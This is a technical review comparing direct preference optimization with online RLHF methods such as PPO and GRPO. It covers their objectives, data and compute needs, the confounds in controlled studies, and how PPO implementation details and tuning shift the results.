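# DPO and online RLHF in controlled comparisons

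## The two training pipelines being compared

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and online reinforcement learning from human feedback (online RLHF) both train a language model on judgments about which answers are better. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers. Both methods start from the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Both use preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and one as worse (the rejected answer). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

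Online RLHF is the older method. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Rafailov's group at Stanford introduced DPO in May 2023, showing that the mathematical objective of RLHF also leads to a much simpler procedure without reinforcement learning.

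### The shared goal

In this literature a language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Suppose some function $r(x,y)$ scored every answer for quality. Both methods then aim at the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

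This is the average score of the policy's own answers, minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has diverged. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

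The penalty is needed because $r$ is an estimate, reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy will eventually find answers that score high but are of poor quality. The penalty also preserves variety, since the policy can otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Nobody observes $r$ directly, only choices between answers. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two:

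$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, and DPO's derivation relies on this. The model also allows for disagreement, which real data contain. Ouyang's trained labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

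### Online RLHF with PPO

The classical pipeline fits $r$ first and optimises against it afterwards. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model was an SFT model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training minimised

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

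over the pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected answer, which is to say that it made the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. From then on the reward model stands in for the labellers. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached, and it runs as a loop:

1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
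2. The reward model gives each complete answer a score.
3. At every token, the training code subtracts $\beta$ times the log of the policy's probability over the reference model's.
4. An update raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less.
5. The updated policy writes the next batch.

The update rule in the fourth step is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. "More than expected" requires an expectation, and PPO gets it from a value network, a further model that predicts the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens so far. The gap between outcome and prediction, smoothed over the tokens, is the advantage $A_t$. For each token PPO then maximises

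$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. The clipping is a brake. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20% since sampling, so a single batch can push the policy only so far before new answers have to come in.

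### What GRPO changes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the loop and the clipped update but drops the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, and accurate value estimates at every token are hard to learn because the reward model usually scores only the last token.

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the expected score. In its basic form, it subtracts this mean from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of that answer as its advantage. For example, if one of four attempts at a maths problem is right (score 1) and three are wrong (score 0), the right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage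 is zero and only the KL penalty contributes to the policy update from that group. GRPO adds this penalty directly to the loss instead of deducting it from the reward.

According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO reduces the copies of the language model in memory from three (policy, reference and value function) to two, not counting the reward model, because it drops the value function. But GRPO calculates an answer's advantage only by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt, so practitioners often sample far more answers per prompt than with PPO. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64. In both algorithms, a program such as a set of unit tests or an answer checker can replace the reward model where the task permits, an approach known as a verifiable reward.

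### DPO

DPO has neither a separate reward model nor a sampling loop. Its loss follows from the shared goal in two moves. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective above is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the total is one, and solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

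The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which makes it very expensive even to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone and so cancels from the Bradley-Terry difference, turning the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

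The implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, scores an answer by how much more or less likely the DPO-trained policy is to produce it than the reference model is. For each pair, a training step needs four log-probabilities, one for each of the two stored answers under the policy and under the reference model. Lambert implements the core of the loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training.

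Each DPO step pushes the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Pairs get more weight the more the implicit reward favours the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising that prediction to 90% requires multiplying the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. If each answer is 200 tokens long and the change is spread evenly, the probability of each token rises by roughly 6% in the chosen answer and falls by roughly 5% in the rejected one.

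DPO does not measure KL divergence on the policy's own answers. It uses the reference model only on the stored pairs, so the dataset and $\beta$ determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, as Lambert notes. Online RL computes its KL penalty on fresh samples throughout training. The derivation shows that the two methods lead to the same policy if Bradley-Terry holds and each method finds its exact solution. A finite run on a finite set of pairs does not guarantee an exact solution, so the two methods can produce different policies in practice.

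### What each method consumes

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs to the two pipelines. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs. PPO uses the pairs to train a reward model, then needs prompts for the policy to answer, which may come from the pairs or from a different, larger collection. DPO takes less computation and engineering effort. The table also includes GRPO and an online form of DPO.

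| Method | Preference pairs | Extra unlabelled prompts | Fresh samples | Reward calls | Networks in memory while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | Train the policy directly | No use for them | None | None | Policy, reference |
| DPO, online | Train the reward model, if there is one | Can use them | Two or more per prompt | One per answer, or one comparison per pair | Policy, reference, reward model or judge |
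| PPO | Train the reward model, if there is one | Can use them | At least one per prompt | One per answer | Policy, reference, value network, reward model |
| GRPO | Train the reward model, if there is one | Can use them | A group per prompt | One per answer | Policy, reference, reward model |

Offline DPO can use even less memory. Because the reference model and the stored answers never change, a developer can compute the model's log-probabilities for those answers once and then unload it. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half. Online methods need one fewer network if a checking program replaces the reward model.

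### The loss and the data source are separate choices

DPO takes up two rows because its loss can be applied to answers from any source. It needs two answers and a label, and it works the same way whether the answers were written earlier by a different model or just now by the current policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the online version, which samples several answers from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, applies the DPO loss with the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and repeats with new samples. A 2024 variant called online AI feedback (OAIF) needs no trained reward model. It samples two answers at each step and prompts another language model to pick the better one, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains.

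Some methods fall between these two pipelines. Iterative DPO trains in rounds, each on new pairs from the latest model. Semi-online DPO refreshes the sampling model more often, but not at every update. A developer can also generate one batch of the model's own answers before training and mix it with older pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid the overhead of keeping a judge in the training loop.

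PPO and GRPO allow much less choice of where the samples come from, because their update compares the current policy with the one that generated the batch and relies on the two being close. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies how stale the samples are for DPO but not for GRPO, on the grounds that GRPO's behaviour on old samples is theoretically unclear. Three of the four combinations of loss and data source are therefore in regular use, while PPO on a fixed dataset is rare.

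A comparison labelled "DPO against PPO" therefore usually changes both the loss and whether the policy trains on its own current answers, and it may change more. *DeepSeekMath* breaks every training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that turns rewards into updates. Under this breakdown, DPO and GRPO differ in all three. DPO uses a rule to sort the SFT model's samples by correctness, while GRPO uses a reward model to score samples from the current policy.

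The same paper isolates the effect of the data source in an experiment that uses neither loss. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own correct answers. One version drew samples from the SFT model and the other from the current policy, with the same correctness check. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two performed equally well early in training, when the policy had barely changed and the samples were nearly alike. Later, the online version did clearly better on both benchmarks. This is one small model from early 2024, and the result may not carry over to pairwise losses. But the data source made a difference with the loss held fixed, so a win for PPO over offline DPO does not by itself show that PPO's loss is better.

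### The puzzle of early 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. In the original DPO paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO also beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

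The split is probably due in part to how accessible each method was. Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF pipelines in the open, and most open models described as aligned had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. It took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted a lot of further research. Academic leaderboards may therefore have reflected which method outsiders could get running as much as which one was better. Commercial chatbots and leaderboard entries also differ in base model, data, labelling budget and engineering staff, so comparing them reveals little about the algorithms. The contrast led Xu and colleagues to ask whether DPO was truly superior, and whether PPO could do substantially better than it had so far on the benchmarks where it looked weak.

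## What has to be held equal for a fair comparison

A controlled study of DPO and PPO can match nine things: the starting model, the preference pairs, the prompts, the reward signal, the loss, the tuning effort, the compute, the distance the policy moves from its reference model, and the evaluation. No study can match all nine, because the two pipelines use different inputs and matching one quantity usually makes another unequal. Which quantities are matched therefore determines which question the study answers.

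### Models, data and rewards

It is easy to start both methods from the same model, but that does not make their training data equally close to what the model itself would generate. Ivison and colleagues started both from Tülu 2 13B. The answers in UltraFeedback, the best of their datasets, came from 17 other models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia 12B. DPO trained on those answers, while PPO updated the policy only on answers the policy itself had generated.

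The same experiment held the labelled data equal, at 60,908 pairs for most datasets. But in the PPO run, the policy also answered each prompt once, which added about 61,000 answers that the DPO run didn't use. This is fair if a developer wants to know which method gets more out of a fixed set of labels, because generating answers is part of PPO, but it confounds a comparison of the two losses.

Differences in prompts can also skew a comparison. *Humanline* (2025) compares offline with online DPO using the same prompt collection, about the same volume of training data, and the same reward model that labelled the offline pairs. But the online run trains on a more varied set of prompts, which may give it an additional advantage.

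Two methods can also use the same reward model but get different amounts of information from it. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the same 8-billion-parameter reward model scores every method's answers to open-ended instructions. GRPO uses the scores of all the answers in a group, while DPO uses only the best and worst answers and ignores how far apart their scores are. On maths problems, DPO picks one correct and one incorrect answer at random and discards the rest.

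The loss is the hardest of these to match, because PPO has no obvious offline form. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by leaving PPO out and using IPO for both offline and online training. IPO is a relative of DPO whose squared loss pulls the gap between the chosen and rejected answers towards a fixed target. Only the source of the answers differs between the two runs, so the experiment isolates the effect of sampling. Applying the result to PPO requires a further assumption.

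### Tuning, drift and evaluation

Using the same settings for every method does not ensure that each is equally well tuned. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gave every method in the main comparison the same optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data). This prevents the experimenter from favouring one method, but a learning rate that suits one loss may be poor for another. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) first gave PPO the settings they had used for online DPO, but had to cut the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 before PPO performed well. PPO then reached a reward-model score similar to online DPO's but won 53.0% of comparisons with human-written answers, against 57.2% for online DPO. They attributed the lower win rate to PPO's instability and the difficulty of finding good settings.

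Ivison's group instead tuned DPO and PPO separately. For DPO, they tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates. For PPO, they tried four KL coefficients along with different batch sizes and numbers of epochs. With comparable tuning, DPO ended up with three epochs and PPO with one, because longer PPO training brought no improvement and occasionally collapsed.

The distance from the reference model, or KL budget, matters because with both methods the policy's true quality first rises and then falls as training continues. A comparison at an arbitrary checkpoint can therefore pit one method while it is still improving against the other after it has started to decline. Tang and colleagues evaluated policies throughout training and found that the online version had higher win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They used one fixed group of settings online and pooled a sweep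 of settings offline, so the tuning favoured the offline version. But matching KL doesn't account for the extra compute an online run needs to train a preference model and sample answers. Tang and colleagues say they did not prioritise compute.

Studies also differ in how they measure drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues approximate it by the SFT model's perplexity on the policy's answers, which is lower when the SFT model assigns those answers higher probability. A policy that narrows to a few high-probability answers can therefore have low perplexity even when its KL divergence from the SFT model is considerable.

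Using the same benchmarks for each method does not settle when to stop training. Ivison's group extended their best PPO run to three epochs and found that scores kept improving on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. Scores peaked after half an epoch on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, and after one epoch on the maths benchmark GSM8K. A common stopping point therefore equalises training length but may suit one method, or one benchmark, better than another. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* instead uses a common selection rule, taking the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised reward on held-out instructions.

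Each of the five studies uses the same starting model and the same tests for DPO and online RLHF in its main comparisons. The table covers the other seven quantities for these studies.

| Study | Preference pairs | Prompts | Reward signal | Loss | Tuning | Compute | KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues: DPO, PPO | Yes | Yes | Learned from the same pairs | No | Both searched | No | No |
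| Tang and colleagues: offline and online IPO | Yes | Yes | Learned from the same pairs | Yes | Search offline only | No | Yes |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues: online DPO, PPO, RLOO | Same pairs for the reward model | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly shared settings | Quality plotted against time | Quality plotted against drift |
| *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*: DPO, GRPO | Own samples, of differing age | Yes | Yes | Among DPO runs | Settings vary by task | Same GPUs | No |
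| Li: offline methods, GRPO | Among offline methods | Yes | Stored pairs or fresh scores | No | Shared settings | Measured, not matched | No |

None of the five compares offline DPO with an online method at a matched compute budget. This is partly because compute can reasonably be measured by the amount of arithmetic or by the time taken, and the two measures give very different results.

### Counting the operations

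Suppose the policy, reference, reward and value networks each have $P$ parameters, and a prompt and its answer total $L$ tokens. Running a network forward over these tokens takes about $2PL$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. Training on them takes about $6PL$, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass.

DPO trains the policy on both answers in a pair ($12PL$) and runs the reference model forward on both ($4PL$), for a total of $16PL$. A PPO step on one sampled answer involves more networks:

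| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Policy writes the answer | $2PL$ |
| Reward model scores it | $2PL$ |
| Reference model computes its log-probabilities | $2PL$ |
| Policy computes its log-probabilities before the update | $2PL$ |
| Value network makes its predictions | $2PL$ |
| Policy update | $6PL$ |
| Value network update | $6PL$ |
| **Total** | **$22PL$** |

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training in the same terms, as forward passes through the policy, the reference model and the value network, followed by backward passes through the policy and the value network. Training the reward model adds $12PL$ operations per pair. With one prompt per pair and a single pass through all the data, PPO takes $34PL$ operations per pair, about twice DPO's $16PL$. For a model with $P$ = 13 billion parameters, $L$ = 500 tokens and 60,908 pairs, the totals are roughly $1.3 \times 10^{19}$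 operations for PPO and $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ for DPO.

DPO uses about half as much compute as PPO, so equalising compute means training DPO for longer. It could make a second pass over the same pairs, which raises the risk of overfitting, or it could train on about 129,000 labelled pairs, compared with 61,000 for PPO. With the larger dataset, the two methods would no longer be matched on preference data, and human labels can cost far more than the GPU time.

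The ratio is sensitive to the assumptions. Checking answers with a program instead of a reward model reduces PPO to $20PL$ per answer. GRPO has no value network and takes about $14PL$ per answer, but *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 answers per prompt, which brings the total to nearly $900PL$ per prompt, 56 times the amount for a DPO pair. The number of epochs can reverse the order. Ivison's three epochs of DPO take $48PL$ per pair, or $40PL$ if the reference model's outputs are saved after the first pass, while their single epoch of PPO takes $34PL$, including the reward model. By this count the DPO run did more arithmetic, but it finished in a fraction of the time.

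### Why training time differs by more

The discrepancy comes from generation. When a network trains on a stored answer, a GPU can process all its tokens in parallel. When the network generates an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so the network has to run once per token, and each run reads every weight from memory.

A 13-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision occupies 26 gigabytes. On a GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second, generating a single 500-token answer takes at least 4.3 seconds. A forward pass over the finished answer takes about 0.03 seconds if the GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Both require the same $2PL$ operations. Generating many answers at once lets them share each read of the weights, so the real gap depends heavily on the batch size.

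Ivison's group spent more than 95% of their PPO training time generating answers. They cut a run from 60 hours to 12 by increasing the number of prompts answered at once from 64 to 512, while keeping the total number of answers and updates the same. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, which they attribute to the policy training on slightly outdated answers. That drop is hard to interpret because they report 62.2 for the same PPO setup in their main comparison.

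| Study and model | Hardware | DPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, 13B | TPUv3 pods | 9 hours, offline | PPO: 3 days; reward model: about 10 hours |
| Li, 0.5B | H100 GPUs | 4 minutes on one, offline | GRPO: 183 minutes on two |
| Li, 1.5B | H100 GPUs | 20 minutes on one, offline | GRPO: about 84 minutes on two |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, 8B | 8 H100 GPUs | 213 minutes, online | PPO: 507 minutes |

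In Ivison's experiments, PPO took about eight times as long as DPO, or nine times with the reward model counted separately. The ratio in chip-hours could be twice as high, because the group used pods of two sizes and reports that PPO ran on the larger, but not which size DPO used.

In Li's comparison, GRPO took about 4 times as long as DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 46 times as long at 0.5 billion. These ratios double in GPU-hours because GRPO used two GPUs and DPO used one. The same GRPO training took more than twice as long on the smaller model as on the larger one. It should not have, so something other than arithmetic took up most of that run, and the ratio of 46 is a poor guide to how much compute GRPO inherently needs. Li's compute budget also leaves out generating the preference pairs, which came from the model's own answers. A developer who has to create the offline data also needs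 compute for generation, but uses it earlier and in large batches.

Noukhovitch's figures are for a different comparison, in which both runs are online. PPO still took 2.4 times as long. If both runs sampled the same number of answers, PPO should have taken about 1.8 times as long, based on operation counts of $22PL$ per answer against $12PL$. The group attributes the slowdown to the value network, which must also be trained and takes up memory, forcing smaller batches.

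The choice of generation software matters as much as these other factors. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the same group found that vLLM, a specialised generation library, was 12 times faster than Hugging Face's transformers, which many researchers use for training. An online method can therefore look several times faster or slower to train depending on which library a lab uses.

### Quality against time

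One way to combine compute and quality is to divide GPU-hours by points gained. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's GRPO run used 0.10 GPU-hours per percentage point gained on GSM8K, and DPO used 0.018. By that measure DPO was more than five times as efficient, but it gained 17.9 points to GRPO's 26.8. A developer cannot tell from this average whether DPO would ever have made up the remaining nine points with more training, so a curve of quality over training time is more useful.

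Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted such curves to see whether online training could be made faster. In ordinary synchronous training, the GPUs that generate answers sit idle while the others update the policy, and vice versa. In their asynchronous version, both groups work at once, so the policy always trains on answers generated one update earlier.

To test how staleness affects each loss, they trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model labelling the pairs and judging the results. The policy generated $N$ batches of answers and then trained on them one after another. $N$ ranged from 1 to 64, and every run used about 130,000 answers in total. PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose, though there was little difference between 1 and 2. Plotted against drift, however, all the PPO runs lay on roughly the same curve, so stale data slowed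 the policy's progress along the curve but did not lower the win rate at a given drift. Staleness would therefore look harmful in a study that matched the number of updates, but not in one that matched only drift.

The loss also affected how well training tolerated stale answers. PPO did best with fresh answers, but online DPO degraded less as they aged, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Online DPO draws two answers per prompt where PPO draws one, but fine-tuning on the better of two answers was not robust to staleness. This suggests that online DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good answer with a bad one. Larger policies also tolerated more staleness, but larger reward models did not increase tolerance.

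The group then measured actual training time with online DPO. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the asynchronous version reached the same win rate and drift 25% faster, but only that version used vLLM, so the speedup can't be attributed to asynchrony alone. In their test on an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, both versions used vLLM. Both won 57.2% of comparisons with human answers, and the asynchronous one took 28% less time according to one of the paper's tables and 38% less according to another. Asynchronous PPO saved only about 12%. Overlapping generation and training can save at most the time taken by the shorter phase. Here a synchronous step took 21 seconds for generation and 33 for training, and moving data and weights between GPUs used up part of the possible saving.

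On GSM8K, where a program checked the answers of a 1-billion-parameter model, asynchronous training scored 52.6% in 129 minutes, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes for synchronous training. RLOO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value network with other answers to the same prompt, scored 50.0% in 385 minutes. PPO scored 50.3% in 864 minutes, but this is weaker evidence because the group took the result from another team's run on different GPUs. That team's improved version of PPO scored 53.4% but took about 68 hours, so the ranking depends on how much time a developer is willing to allow for training.

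Speeding up training can also move the policy further from its starting point, which uses up more of the KL budget. When generation was faster than training, the group had the policy write four answers per prompt and trained on only the best and the worst. This reached the same win rate as synchronous training 2.5 times faster, but the policy drifted further. Training repeatedly on the same answers also increased the drift.

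Later work has applied asynchronous training to large distributed systems. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports a negligible loss in performance compared with fully on-policy training when outdated samples are corrected for. How old the samples can be depends on the algorithm. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that very stale data destabilises GRPO because a few answers come to dominate each update. Lowering the learning rate when this happens and adjusting the baseline kept training stable with answers 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old samples matches or beats GRPO on competition maths and code with fewer samples. The eightfold difference in Ivison's 2024 runs is therefore probably larger than a developer would see with a current asynchronous system.

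## How the tuning of PPO changes the verdict

PPO has far more settings than DPO, and one bad choice can ruin a run. If a study compares DPO with such a run, the measured gap reflects the bad setting as well as any real difference between the methods. Several of the best-known results from 2023 and 2024, including those that made DPO popular, may have this problem.

### The PPO baselines in the original DPO paper

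Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks and used a different kind of PPO baseline for each.

The sentiment task gave GPT-2-large the first two to eight tokens of a film review to continue positively. A pretrained sentiment classifier provided the true reward, which the group used to label the preference pairs and, in some PPO runs, to train the model directly. They tried PPO with the default settings of an open-source library, then wrote a version with normalised rewards, batches of 1,024 answers and further tuning. They varied PPO's KL target and DPO's $\beta$ to measure the reward each method achieved at each level of drift. DPO achieved a higher reward at every level, even when PPO used the true reward.

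That last result points to a problem in the PPO runs. Here PPO trained on the true reward, so reward model errors cannot explain why DPO found policies with higher true reward at the same KL divergence. PPO must have fallen short of the optimum of its own objective, even after tuning.

For summarisation, both methods started from the same public SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and learned to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. The outcome depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (at 0, it always takes the most probable one). At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. This was PPO's best setting, and at high temperatures its performance could fall to the base model's level. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the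 time. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO won 36% against the reference summaries and PPO 26%. The group describe their PPO tuning only for the sentiment task. They hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$ for summarisation, and noted that DPO might do better with more tuning.

The DPO paper did not train a PPO model for dialogue. It tested a public 6-billion-parameter model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), but could find no prompt or temperature at which that model beat the base Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. As a stand-in for PPO, it instead sampled 128 answers from a fine-tuned Pythia model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this or better. The paper's claim to match PPO on dialogue therefore depends on how well best-of-128 sampling represents a good PPO run.

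### Three changes to PPO

Xu and colleagues directly measured the effect of PPO's implementation. They started from a baseline with batches of 64 answers and added three changes one after another. On HH-RLHF, they trained Llama 2 7B and scored its answers with an OpenAssistant reward model that they had not used in training. They also trained CodeLlama 34B on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, where a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k generated programs solves.

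| Test | SFT model | Baseline PPO | + advantage normalisation | + large batch | + moving reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF reward | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| APPS introductory, pass@5 | 38.6% | 18.0% | 38.1% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| APPS interview, pass@5 | 10.1% | 2.4% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| APPS competition, pass@5 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, pass@10 | 0.9% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
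| CodeContest, pass@100 | 4.3% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| CodeContest, pass@1,000 | 12.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 19.6% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. For example, if one program in ten passes its tests and earns a reward of 10, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 1. If the value network predicts 5 for every program, the passing programs get an advantage of +5 and the failing ones −5. Since 90% of the programs fail, most of the update makes the policy's own outputs less likely. Normalisation changes the advantages to +3 and −0.33, the same values it would give if the value network had correctly predicted 1. It protects the policy from constant errors in the value network's predictions and from changes in the scale of the reward.

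A larger batch makes each update less noisy. Xu's group used 512 answers by default, eight times the baseline's 64, which reduces the random error in an average by a factor of about 2.8. A larger batch also helps on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. If 1% of the policy's programs pass, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no correct program, compared with 0.6% for a batch of 512. Dialogue doesn't have this problem, since a reward model gives every answer a graded score. This difference may be why the larger batch helped on code but made no difference on HH-RLHF.

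The third change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy. After an update, the reference weights become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's current weights. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself instead of the SFT model. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference model can hold the policy too close to its starting point on difficult tasks. But a moving reference model also gives PPO a larger KL budget than a DPO run with a fixed one. Their iterative DPO could move away from the SFT model in a similar way, because they replaced its reference model with the latest policy after each round.

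Xu and colleagues credit the large batch with the biggest benefit, but in their results for introductory APPS problems, advantage normalisation added 20.1 percentage points, the large batch 4.2 and the moving reference model 2.1. However, normalisation only brought PPO back to about the level of the SFT model, and the first clear improvement over that level came with the large batch. They also tested the changes in only one order, so the gain from each might have been different in another order.

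On CodeContest, baseline PPO had a second weakness. It solved more problems than the SFT model within 10 or 100 attempts, but fewer within 1,000. Pass@10 alone would have made this run look successful. The policy had probably become more reliable on a few problems while producing less varied programs, so extra attempts helped it less.

On HH-RLHF, by contrast, the untuned PPO baseline achieved 94% of the total gain over the SFT model. DPO scored 0.611, so PPO would have beaten it with or without the three changes. A researcher who tested only on dialogue could have concluded that the changes hardly matter.

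The verdict on APPS depends on how PPO is tuned. With the same 34-billion-parameter model, iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems and baseline PPO solved 18.0%. A study that tested only baseline PPO would have ranked DPO well ahead and reported that both methods made the model worse. Adding advantage normalisation, which takes a few lines of code, was enough for PPO to outperform DPO. On CodeContest, even baseline PPO would probably have ranked ahead, because DPO did so badly there.

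### Details that rarely reach the methods section

Whether PPO works depends partly on implementation choices too small for most papers to mention. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) documented more than 20 of them in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* while reproducing OpenAI's earlier work on TL;DR summarisation.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time it runs. PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ should be exactly 1 before the first update, but dropout makes it deviate and also adds noise to the KL penalty.

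Another detail concerns the token that ends an answer. The reward model learns to produce a meaningful score only at this token, so its score for an unfinished summary is arbitrary. Huang's group gave every summary without an end token a fixed score of −1, which also discourages the policy from rambling. This precaution can fail if the model didn't learn to end its answers during fine-tuning. Many developers use the same token to end answers and to pad short ones to a common length, and because fine-tuning ignores padding, the model never learns to produce that token.

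The group also initialised the value network from the reward model, so that it started with some information about summary quality, and normalised advantages, as Xu's group did. Normalising rewards as well made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, although policies trained with and without reward normalisation did about equally well at any given length.

With these details in place, a single learning rate worked for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, without a search. The group trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

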